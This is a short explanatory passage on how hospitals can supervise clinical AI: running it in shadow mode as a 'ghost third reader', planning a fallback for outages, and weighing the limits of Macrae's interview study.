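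Before relying on a system, hospitals can also run it without letting it affect care. The interviewees described using software as a "ghost third reader" of scans, so that staff could compare its results with their own. A surgical team could record an overlay's output during operations and review the errors later. Supervisors would then learn how the software fails on their own patients and equipment.

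Hospitals also need a plan for when the AI system becomes unavailable. Some interviewees feared that a technical failure, or the collapse of the software company, could disrupt a whole service reorganised around AI. Staff would have to return to the old method at short notice, which requires working equipment and people who still know how to use it.

Macrae's study is a good source of practical concerns, but it doesn't show that addressing them prevents injuries, because the interviews recorded people's views and did not measure how many errors supervisors caught. Nearly half of the participants were regulators, and the most common example was reading scans, so the study may understate how hard it is to supervise AI during a procedure. Some interviewees also worried about why hospitals adopt AI. One developer feared that hospitals would use it to cut costs by employing fewer people, and a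 hospital with that aim would be tempted to save on supervisors too.
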